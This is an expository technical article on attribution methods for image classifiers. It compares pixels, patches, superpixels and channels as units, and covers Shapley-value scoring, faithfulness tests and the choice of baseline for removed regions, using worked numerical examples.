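# Explaining image models by pixel, patch, superpixel and channel

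## Image attribution and the units it can score

Image attribution is a group of techniques for explaining the output of an image classifier, a model that gives a picture one score for each category on a fixed list. An attribution method divides the picture into parts and gives each part a number for its contribution to one of those scores. Researchers usually draw the numbers as a heat map over the picture. They use these maps to trace mistakes and to check whether a correct answer depends on the object itself or on something that often appears next to it.

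In *RISE*, for example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, also predicted "cow". Their map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep in the flock, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

A unit is a part of the image that receives one score. It can be a single pixel, a square patch, an irregular region or a whole colour channel. Someone has to choose the units before scoring starts, and a different choice gives a different explanation.

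### The picture as an array

A digital image is an array of numbers with H rows, W columns and C channels. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide, a size that many classifiers accept, has 50,176 positions. Each position holds a red, a green and a blue intensity, so the array contains 150,528 numbers.

A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^{H\times W\times C}\to\mathbb{R}^{K}$. Its raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, and a final step usually turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. The score of class $y$ on image $x$ is $f_y(x)$. An attribution explains one score at a time, so the same image has one map for "dog" and another for "tennis ball".

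There are four common ways to cut the photograph up.

| Unit | Number of units | Numbers in each unit | Subsets of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 50,176 | 3 | about 10^15,104 |
| Patch, 16 by 16 | 196 | 768 | about 10^59 |
| Superpixel | about 50 | about 3,000 on average | about 10^15 |
| Input channel | 3 | 50,176 | 8 |

A pixel here means one position with its three colour values together, although some methods score each of the image's 150,528 values separately. Patches are the cells of a fixed 14-by-14 grid. Vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of vectors called tokens, typically make one token from each patch (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*).

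A superpixel is a connected region of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. Its edges tend to follow edges in the picture, so a few superpixels might cover the dog and the rest the grass. The number of superpixels is a setting. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) used 50 in *MorphoSHAP* when they compared superpixels with other units. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that the final count depends on the picture and the algorithm.

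Pixels, patches and superpixels divide an image by location. An input channel is one layer of measurements across the whole image, such as all the red intensities, so a score for it doesn't indicate location. Satellite images and medical scans often have other channels, for instance near-infrared light or different types of MRI scan.

"Channel" can also mean a feature-map channel, the grid of activations that one learned filter in a convolutional network produces as it sweeps across the picture. Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an early attribution method, takes a weighted sum of these channels at each location. Its successor, Grad-CAM, gets the weights from gradients. Unlike an input channel, which has a physical meaning and exists before any model does, a feature-map channel belongs to one trained network, and what it responds to has to be worked out separately.

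### Removing units

One way to measure a unit's contribution is to remove it and run the classifier again. The classifier needs a complete array, so other values, called the baseline, must replace the unit. The baseline can be a flat grey, a blur, the dataset average or generated content, and the choice affects every resulting score.

Let N be the set of all n units and S any subset of it. Write $x_S$ for the picture with the units in S kept and all others replaced by the baseline. The value function is then

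$$v(S)=f_y(x_S).$$

So $v(N)$ is the score of the intact photograph and $v(\varnothing)$ the score of the baseline alone. The class $y$ stays the same for every subset, as *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) specifies, even where the masked picture would get another label. The marginal contribution of unit i to S is the change when i joins:

$$\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

This number depends on what is already there. Suppose the photograph has only two units, the dog and the lawn, and the classifier gives these (invented) probabilities for "dog":

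| Units kept | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 |
| lawn only | 0.15 |
| dog only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.90 |

Adding the lawn raises the score by 0.10 if the picture is empty and by 0.30 if it already contains the dog, so the lawn's contribution depends on what else is present. Simple occlusion, which removes one unit at a time from the intact photograph, assigns 0.75 to the dog and 0.30 to the lawn. These add up to 1.05, more than the 0.85 by which the full picture exceeds the baseline. Adding each unit separately to the empty picture gives 0.55 for the dog and 0.10 for the lawn, which add up to only 0.65. Neither total equals 0.85 because 0.20 of the score appears only when the dog and lawn are present together. Occlusion counts that 0.20 twice, and adding units to the empty picture leaves it out.

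### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953 in cooperative game theory, where the units are players who jointly earn a payoff. His method averages each player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could arrive. With the dog and the lawn as players, there are two orders. If the dog comes first, it adds 0.55 and the lawn then adds 0.30. If the lawn comes first, it adds 0.10 and the dog then adds 0.75. The averages are 0.65 for the dog and 0.20 for the lawn. They sum to 0.85, and each includes half of the 0.20 that appears only when both are present.

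For n units the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ such orders. With three units, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single-unit sets and 1/3 for the pair.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, write out for images:

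- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between the photograph and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two units with the same marginal contribution to every subset that contains neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes the output, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

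Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any one order sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, with each intermediate value of $v$ added once and subtracted once. Some texts list only three axioms. For example, Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* states efficiency in a stronger form that already covers the dummy case.

The value of the uniqueness result for explaining a classifier is open to doubt. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that a different set of axioms singles out a different method, Integrated Gradients, and they regard none of the axioms as absolutely necessary. Zhou and colleagues object that symmetry and dummy suit single pixels badly, because neighbouring pixels act together. The axioms also take v as given, so they don't constrain the choice of baseline or units.

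### Why the scores are estimates

The formula runs over every subset of units. Three colour channels have 8 subsets, which a laptop can evaluate almost instantly. Fifty superpixels have about 10^15, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand classifier runs per second. With 196 patches there are about 10^59, too many for any conceivable computer.

In practice, people therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. The most direct method draws a random order of the 196 patches, starts from the baseline, restores the patches one by one and records each change in the output. One order takes at most 197 runs of the model and gives one observation per patch. Averaging over many random orders approaches the true Shapley values. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

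KernelSHAP, the best-known alternative, draws random subsets instead. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts v(S) from which units are present, and the fitted coefficients are the estimated scores. Covert and colleagues found that it needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for vision transformers. With fewer samples, two runs on the same model and photograph can give visibly different maps.

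Shapley estimation is a removal method, one of three broad types of scoring method. Removal methods, which also include occlusion, RISE and the linear-model method LIME, replace units with a baseline and record the change in output, which requires many runs of the model. Gradient methods, such as saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, compute how fast the class score changes when each input number changes slightly. Relevance propagation redistributes the class score backwards from the output, layer by layer, under rules designed to keep the total constant, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains.

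### Measures of an explanation

Two kinds of measurement recur in this literature. The first tests the scores against the model. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in their present form. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant grey, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the class probability as it proceeds until the whole image is grey. The deletion AUC is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the prediction depends on the top-ranked pixels, the curve falls early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. When the scored unit is larger than a pixel, all its pixels share a score and are removed or restored together.

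Suppose a picture has four equal units, and removing them in ranked order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is about 0.24. If removing the units in reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the area is about 0.69, so the first ranking is clearly better.

On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion AUC of 0.108 and an insertion AUC of 0.727 for RISE with ResNet50. Sliding a 64 by 64 occluding window over the picture gave 0.142 and 0.662. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that roughly 27% of the pixels have to be removed before the class disappears from the output. That interpretation is exact only when the probability stays near 1 and then drops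 straight to 0, because a curve that falls gradually can have the same area. Papers also differ in how they scale the output and what they replace removed pixels with, so it is safest to compare AUCs only within one experiment.

The second kind of measurement compares the map with a region that a person has marked. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together:

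$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the dog covers 10,000 pixels, and the map's top 12,000 pixels include 8,000 of them, the IoU is 8,000/14,000, or 0.57. This value depends on the cut-off, here 12,000 pixels. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two summaries: max-IoU, the highest IoU at any cut-off, and AU-IoU, the area under the curve of IoU as the cut-off moves from none of the picture to all of it. A perfect ranking has a max-IoU of 1, but its AU-IoU is lower and depends on the size of the object. For a dog that fills a fifth of the picture, it is about 0.42.

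IoU measures agreement with people, which is different from faithfulness, or how well the scores reflect what the model uses. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map marks the road, which lowers its IoU.

### What the choice of unit decides

The right unit depends on the question. Pixel scores measure the effect of single positions, and patch scores measure the effect of cells whose borders are drawn without regard to the picture's contents. Superpixel scores show which visible regions matter, and channel scores show which measurements the model needs. In game-theoretic terms, Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the units as players, so changing the units defines a different game.

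In the dog and lawn example, splitting the dog changes the lawn's score. If we split the dog into a head and a body and keep the lawn, the classifier and the baseline the same, the four values above still hold. Suppose the new values are 0.40 for the head alone, 0.10 for the body alone, 0.75 for head and lawn, and 0.45 for body and lawn. The three-unit formula then gives 0.45 to the head, 0.15 to the body and 0.25 to the lawn. The total is still 0.85, but the dog's share falls from 0.65 to 0.60 and the lawn's rises from 0.20 to 0.25, although the lawn's region hasn't changed. Both sets of scores are exact Shapley values, so approximation error doesn't explain the difference.

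Real classifiers show the same dependence. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on ImageNet photographs with two sets of units and averaged the results over three networks. Using 50 superpixels gave a deletion AUC of 0.223 and an insertion AUC of 0.736. Using regions from Otsu thresholding, which separates a picture into bright and dark areas, gave much worse scores of 0.406 and 0.553. Some of that gap comes from the test itself, because very coarse units leave little to rank.

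Finer units can also reveal effects that a coarse score combines. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined a network that outlines structures in three-dimensional scans, using whole organs as units in one set-up and pieces of organs in another. When the value function measured false positives, meaning tissue the network had wrongly marked, pieces of the same organ sometimes had scores of opposite sign. One score per organ is enough for a developer who wants to know which organs matter, but scores for the pieces are more useful for tracking down false positives.

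## What is lost when pixels are treated as independent coordinates

Reshaping a photograph into a list of numbers loses no information. In an array with W columns and C channels, the value at row r, column s and channel k goes to position $(rW+s)C+k$, counting from zero, so anyone who knows W and C can put it back. In a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, vertically adjacent pixels are 672 places apart in the list.

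The loss comes later, in the scoring, when flat attribution treats the entries of the list as separate units. It ignores which entries are neighbours, which belong to the same object and, if every colour value has its own score, which come from the same pixel.

"Independent" can also have a statistical meaning. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes removal methods by two separate choices: what replaces the removed features, and how the resulting outputs combine into scores. Filling in a pixel without regard to its neighbours assumes statistical independence, which is part of the first choice. Flatness belongs to the second, so it would remain even if the filling were perfect.

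### Shuffling the pixels

A thought experiment shows what a flat method ignores. Someone shuffles the 50,176 pixels of a photograph into visual static by a fixed rearrangement σ, and adds a first step to the classifier that undoes σ. The classifier's output is the same as before for every picture. If the baseline goes through the same shuffle, the new value function v′ satisfies

$$v'(\sigma(S))=v(S)\quad\text{for every subset } S.$$

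Many removal methods compute a unit's score as a weighted sum of the values v(S). Lin and colleagues tabulate the weights for occlusion, the Shapley value, an idealised form of RISE and the Banzhaf value, which averages a unit's marginal contribution over all subsets equally. In each case the weight depends only on the size of S and on whether S contains the unit. Shuffling changes neither, so

$$\phi_{\sigma(i)}(v')=\phi_i(v).$$

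Suppose a photograph's pixels are shuffled, and the model is modified to undo the shuffle before processing them. A method that treats pixels as independent coordinates gives each pixel the same score as before, now at its new position. The heat map looks like noise, as the shuffled photograph does, but undoing the shuffle restores the original map exactly, so the method can't have used information about which pixels were adjacent. A method that scores 16-by-16 patches would give different results, because each patch of the shuffled picture would contain 256 pixels from all over the photograph.

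Shuffling an image's pixels without adjusting the classifier to match can change its output if the classifier relies on their arrangement. *Atomizer-IO* (2026) tests this dependence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Removing position information from its network cut accuracy from 99.37% to 29.48%. Most of the evidence there is in the arrangement of the pixels. When scores treat pixels as independent coordinates, arrangement affects them only through the model's outputs.

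### An object with n pixels

Suppose a classifier recognises an object that covers n pixels, but only if a second cue c, which is a single unit, is also present. It outputs 1 if the picture contains c and at least k of the n object pixels, and 0 otherwise.

In any random order of the n + 1 units, the output jumps from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the unit that causes the jump gets all the credit for that order. An object pixel causes it whenever fewer than k object pixels come before c. The number of object pixels before c is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, so the object's total Shapley value is

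$$\sum_{i\in\text{object}}\phi_i=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If any one pixel suffices, the object gets 1/(n + 1). If the classifier needs all of them, it gets n/(n + 1). The cue gets the rest. For n = 99:

| Object pixels needed | Flat Shapley, whole object | Flat Shapley, each object pixel | Occlusion, each object pixel | Shapley, object as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.50 |
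| 50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |

In all three rows, the output is 0 without the object, yet the object's flat share ranges from 1% to 99%. Scoring the object as one unit gives it 50% in every row, because there are then two units and the classifier needs both.

The flat share therefore measures redundancy as well as importance, and it also depends on resolution. Doubling the picture's height and width turns 99 object pixels into 396. If one of them is still enough for the classifier, the object's share falls from 1% to about 0.25%. If the classifier needs about half of them at either resolution, the share stays near 50%.

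Single-pixel occlusion does worse in the redundant case. Removing one of the object's 99 pixels leaves 98 others, so the output doesn't change and every pixel scores zero. If the classifier needs every pixel, each one scores 1, and the object's scores add up to 99. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) cites earlier experiments on real networks in which removing patches gave more meaningful maps than removing single pixels.

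Sampling makes credit hard to see when it is spread thinly over many pixels. When one object pixel suffices, the object receives credit only in orders that begin with c. About ten of 1,000 random orders will begin this way, and each gives its credit to a single object pixel. The estimated map would show about ten isolated dots on the object and exactly zero on its other pixels, although all 99 object pixels have the same true score.

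In a real photograph, the second cue has its own pixels. If it also covers 99 pixels, and the classifier needs all of them but only one object pixel, the object gets credit only when every cue pixel is added before any object pixel. The probability of that is about 4 × 10^-59. If the object and the cue were treated as two units, each would still get 50%.

Redundancy can also make the ranking misleading. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) warns that the pixels with the highest Shapley values need not form the most informative set, because the scores do not account for overlapping information. For example, suppose pixels a and b are duplicates that add 0.6 to the output if at least one is present, and pixel d adds 0.2 whenever it is present. The Shapley values of a, b and d are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the top two are a and b. Keeping those two adds 0.6, whereas keeping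 a and d adds 0.8.

### Splitting a unit in other fields

Voting theorists call a version of this problem the paradox of size. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The n-pixel example is such a game, in which the cue has weight n, each object pixel has weight 1, and the quota is n + k.

In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) studied how splitting a player in two changes its share of power. In their example, three players of weight 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/3, and one of them then splits into two players of weight 1. If the quota is 6, so that everyone must agree, the two new players' combined share rises to 1/2. With a quota of 5 it falls to 1/6, and with a quota of 4 it stays at 1/3. They proved that a two-way split can at most double a player's share, but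 can reduce it by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players.

When inputs are scored individually, a group's total score can change if the same information is encoded differently. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit model whose inputs are a borrower's income, the number of payments overdue by less than three months, and the number overdue by longer. In its example, the borrower has 0 short delays and 40 long ones. Either income or the long-delay count alone brings the output close to 1, so each gets 1/2 and the short-delay count gets 0. The same history could instead be recorded as the total number of delays and the number of long ones, both 40. Any of the three inputs is then enough alone, so each gets 1/3, and the payment history's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although the model's prediction is the same. Treating the payment history as one unit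 gives it 1/2 under both encodings.

### What separate scores cannot reproduce

The complaint can be made more precise by asking how well any set of separate scores could describe a model. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for self-attributing networks, which compute their prediction as a sum of contributions from subsets $G_i$ of the input. A per-feature model has one subset for each feature, while a group-based model may use larger, possibly overlapping subsets.

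Let $\alpha_i$ be the contribution of subset $G_i$ for the intact input x, and let $f^*$ be the function to explain. The insertion error for a set S of kept features is

$$\text{InsErr}(S)=\Bigl|f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)-\sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\Bigr|.$$

The insertion error for a subset of features S compares the true effect of inserting S into an empty input with the summed contributions of all groups that lie wholly inside S. The total insertion error sums this error over all $2^d$ subsets of d features.

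Their test function has three equal blocks of features, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, each feature being 0 or 1. If $P_k$ is the product of all the features in block $S_k$, the function is

$$p=P_1P_2+P_2P_3.$$

With one feature in each block, this is $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$. All three features together are worth 2, but feature 2 alone is worth 0, and so are features 1 and 3 together. Separate scores can't match these values, because the scores of {2} and {1, 3} must add up to the score of all three. The errors on these three sets therefore total at least 2. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3 achieve this minimum, with a total error of exactly 2 over all subsets. Two overlapping groups, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, each contributing 1, reproduce every value.

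For larger d, You and colleagues wrote the search for the best scores as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. They proved that any feasible solution of its dual, a companion problem, gives a lower bound on the total error of every per-feature model. The theorem gives no rate of growth, so they solved the problem numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve, which rises by about 22% with each added feature. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 features.

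They did the same for deletion error, which measures the effect of removing features. A single product of all d features is enough to produce large errors, because removing any one of them eliminates the whole output. The fitted total error nearly doubles with each added feature, though its continued growth is again a conjecture.

These totals can mislead because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. In the insertion example, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of $2^{d/3+1}$. With 18 features that is 128 over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 on average. Most masked inputs lack some necessary feature, so their true value is 0 and the zero scores are right. But the same scores are wrong by 2 on the intact input, which most needs explaining. The deletion result is more serious because, with 20 features, equal scores of 0.1 give a total error of 184,755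 over 1,048,576 subsets, an average of 0.18 on an output that is either 0 or 1.

The bound in You et al. doesn't support their broad conclusion that per-feature models are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data. It holds the contributions fixed at their values for the intact image, whereas their own definition allows the coefficients to change with the input. A per-feature model could therefore predict each input correctly even if its scores for one input fail to predict the effect of masking.

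The positive result is fully proved. If a polynomial's terms involve m different sets of features, m groups matching those sets are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. He, Shan and Zhou (2025) recall in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* that any cooperative game is a unique weighted sum of elementary games, each of which has value 1 if all the members of a particular subset are present. With d features there can be up to $2^d-1$ of these, so m can be very large and an exact explanation may be far too long to read. The groups in the example also share block $S_2$, but superpixels can't overlap because each pixel belongs to only one.

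Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour. They recommend defining the task first, after which running the model repeatedly can outperform more complex attribution methods. Their theorem depends on how complicated the model can be, whereas separate scores already fail on the polynomial above, which has only two terms.

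### Models that add up groups

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, an early group-based model with fixed groups. BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes small square patches separately. A linear classifier turns each patch's features into evidence for every class, and the network averages this evidence over the image. The resulting heat map shows exactly how the patches add up to the prediction.

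BagNet ignores where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Even so, with patches 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, an early deep network. The heat maps also showed that BagNet used shortcuts. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training pictures tend to hold the fish up.

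Sum-of-Parts, the model that You and colleagues propose, learns its groups for each picture. It has three parts:

1. A group generator uses attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against one another, to choose up to 20 groups. Each group contains 20% of the patches, about 39 of 196, and groups may overlap.
2. A frozen backbone, here an already trained vision transformer, classifies the picture once for each group, with all patches outside the group blacked out.
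3. A sparse selector gives each group a weight, often exactly zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the group predictions.

Training adjusts the generator and the selector using only the correct class labels, so nobody has to mark the groups by hand.

You et al. tested it on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, using one picture per class. For comparison, they turned existing methods into one-group models. "SHAP, one group" in the table below keeps the 20% of patches with the highest estimated Shapley values and classifies the picture from those alone. FRESH uses attention to choose a single subset.

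| Model | Error rate | IoU with object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone on the full picture | 0.097 | – | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP, one group | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.595 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.759 | 0.417 |

Sum-of-Parts makes far fewer errors than BagNet, but that comparison mixes the effect of grouping with the effect of the network, since BagNet is a convolutional network with its own training. The one-group SHAP model is a fairer comparison because it uses the same backbone. Its error rate differs from that of Sum-of-Parts by only four percentage points, with reported uncertainties of 1.7 and 2.7 points. SHAP was at a disadvantage because each method could run the backbone only 20 times, far too few for good Shapley estimates on 196 patches. The learned groups have a clearer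 advantage in how well they overlap with the object.

Accuracy improved with more groups but levelled off at five. Using two groups instead of five raised the error rate by six percentage points. Another experiment tested whether the shapes of the groups revealed the class. A separate network that received only the masks predicted the class no better than chance, so the generator wasn't encoding the label in the masks.

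Sum-of-Parts raises the error rate from 9.7% to 26.7%. Its explanation is exact, but it explains Sum-of-Parts rather than the backbone that someone may have wanted to explain. An opaque transformer makes each group's prediction, so the explanation also doesn't show how the contents of a group lead to its prediction.

### Do the Shapley axioms fail for images?

Zhou and colleagues blame two of the Shapley axioms, symmetry and dummy, for the poor performance of pixel scores. On symmetry, they argue that a pixel's effect in a convolutional network depends on its position and its neighbours, so two pixels will rarely make the same contribution to every subset of the other pixels. That is probably true, but it isn't an objection to the axiom, which requires equal scores only for pixels that do make the same contributions. If no two pixels do, the axiom has no effect on the scores.

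They consider a pixel whose neighbours in a coherent region entirely absorb its influence, so that removing it changes nothing while they remain. They conclude that the dummy axiom wrongly gives about zero attribution to every pixel in the region, even though the network needs the region as a whole.

However, a dummy must have no effect when added to any subset, including subsets without its neighbours. In the n-pixel example with k = 1, adding one object pixel to the cue alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so that pixel isn't a dummy, and its score is 0.0001. A group of true dummies also has no effect as a whole, because adding them one at a time never changes the output. Zhou and colleagues state their condition only for subsets inside the region, but the same argument still shows that the region on its own gives the same output as the baseline.

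They replace the two axioms with group versions and adopt the Owen value, a form of the Shapley value for grouped units. But Owen kept the ordinary dummy axiom. He and colleagues list his five axioms from 1977: efficiency, additivity, symmetry within groups, symmetry between groups, and a score of zero for any single player that never changes the outcome. The Owen value therefore gives a dummy pixel a score of zero, as the Shapley value does.

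The group dummy axiom of Zhou and colleagues is also too strong. It requires a score of zero for every pixel in a group that has no effect when added as a whole. Suppose a region has two pixels. Whatever other pixels are present outside the region, adding the first alone raises the output by 0.3, adding the second alone lowers it by 0.3, and adding both leaves it unchanged. The Owen value gives them 0.3 and −0.3, which violates the axiom. The version in Chen and colleagues requires only that the group's scores sum to zero, and these do.

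Credit is still spread thinly, because every pixel counts as a separate player. If the whole object counts as a single player, the same four axioms give it 50% of the credit. The Owen value makes the same correction, since a group's total equals the Shapley value it would have as a single player. In the redundant case, each object pixel would get about 0.005, fifty times its score without grouping.

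Zhou and colleagues report mixed results on ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset. Their method had a higher mean IoU with object outlines than plain SHAP (0.338 against 0.278) but a lower score for agreement with bounding boxes (0.471 against 0.615). Both measures compare the map with human annotations, so neither can show which axioms suit the model.

### The case for flat scores

Flat scores reflect the structure of a picture. Each v(S) comes from running the complete classifier on a two-dimensional image, so if the classifier responds to edges, shapes or the distance between two eyes, these affect the scores. The scoring rule adds no assumptions about which pixels belong together. On this view, a score of 0.0001 for a redundant pixel is correct, because that pixel is nearly dispensable. The mistake is to add up 99 such scores and read the total as the importance of the object.

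Nearby pixels may not be the right groups for every model. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that receive each pixel as a separate token and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. On reduced-resolution ImageNet pictures, their largest model reached 76.9% accuracy, against 75.6% for the same model with 2-by-2 patches. On CIFAR-100, which has 32-by-32 pictures, a smaller model reached 86.4% with individual pixels and 83.7% with patches. These experiments didn't test explanations, but they show that a network can learn spatial relations from data alone.

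Grouping pixels relies on the analyst's assumptions, which may be wrong. Suppose the second cue in the n-pixel example is a watermark on the object, and a segmentation algorithm puts both in one region. That region gets 100% of the credit, so the classifier appears to rely on the object. If one object pixel suffices, flat scores give the watermark 99%, which would at least alert someone to the problem. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* points out more generally that nobody knows in advance which pixels depend on one another. It proposes scoring the network's neurons instead, since each responds to a combination of pixels that the network itself has learned.

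The object's 50% also depends on the picture and how it is divided into regions, so it is not a fixed property of the classifier. Splitting the object into a head and a body can change its share, as it did for the dog on the lawn. If the picture contains two dogs and either is enough alongside the cue, the dogs together get 1/3 and the cue gets 2/3. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also observes that a region with a high average contribution can be redundant with another region.

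How much the interactions matter varies between networks. Brendel and Bethge measured this by masking well-separated patches one at a time, adding up the changes in the class score, and comparing the sum with the change from masking all the patches at once. The two are equal if the patches don't interact. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed little interaction between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Adding up the separate effects of distant regions is therefore a reasonable approximation for VGG-16 but riskier for the deeper networks.

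## Choosing what replaces a removed region

Every removal score compares a unit's original content with the baseline that replaces it, so changing the baseline can change the score.

A linear classifier shows how. If $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+c$, replacing $x_i$ with the baseline value $b_i$ changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, so occlusion and the Shapley value agree:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-b_i).$$

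A pixel that already matches the baseline gets zero attribution, however large its weight. Suppose a classifier detects darkness by computing $4-(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$. Its output is 2 for a picture with two black pixels (0) and two white ones (1).

| Baseline | Each black pixel | Each white pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

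Each row is a correct set of Shapley values. Yet with the black baseline, the black pixels get no credit, even though the classifier detects only darkness. Filling removed regions with black could likewise hide the importance of the black sheep that ResNet50 mistook for a cow.

The colour that "zero" represents depends on when it is inserted, because many programs subtract the dataset's mean colour before the picture reaches the network. A zero is black if inserted before that step and the mean colour if inserted after it. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) reports that RISE uses the mean colour.

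### The options

| Replacement | What stays in the picture | Cost per subset | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | The region's outline | One run | Regions of the same colour get no credit |
| Mean of each colour channel | The region's outline | One run | Regions close to the mean get little credit |
| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | One run | A large object can stay recognisable |
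| Random noise | The outline, filled with static | Several runs, to average | The static is itself a strong texture |
| Neighbour interpolation | A smooth continuation of the surroundings | One run and a set of equations | Large gaps become featureless smears |
| Generated infill | A plausible scene | One or more runs of a generator | The generator may repaint the evidence |
| Content from other images | Natural texture | Many runs, to average | The new content can contradict the old |
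| Dropped tokens | Only the other patches | One shortened run | It needs a transformer, and gaps may still be unfamiliar |

A plain picture isn't neutral to a trained network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a ResNet-50 pictures made entirely of baseline content, and for most baselines it confidently predicted some class. That prediction inflates v(∅), the starting point for any score for that class. Black is still a common baseline. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) used it for Integrated Gradients and related methods in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, citing standard practice.

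Blur has the opposite weakness, because it leaves too much information in the region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that they could still roughly tell a picture's class after blurring the whole picture.

Generated infill usually comes from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. *IBO* (2024) applies one to microscope images of tissue, where plain fills produce samples unlike any real slide. Picard and colleagues give a case in which infill fails. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. The generator fills gaps to match their surroundings, so it paints snow whether someone removes the snow or the dog. Neither removal lowers the score much, so the map doesn't show that the classifier relies on snow.

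Dropping tokens avoids the need for a substitute. The transformer discards the tokens of the removed patches before the attention layers, and the other tokens keep their position encodings. If a region doesn't follow the patch grid, Jain and colleagues drop the token of every patch it touches, which removes slightly more than the region.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the distortion that arises when a prediction depends on the mask instead of the visible content. They removed 16-by-16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. With half of each picture black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Many of its predictions changed even when the least salient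 patches were removed first. The transformer kept its original prediction until many more patches were removed, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

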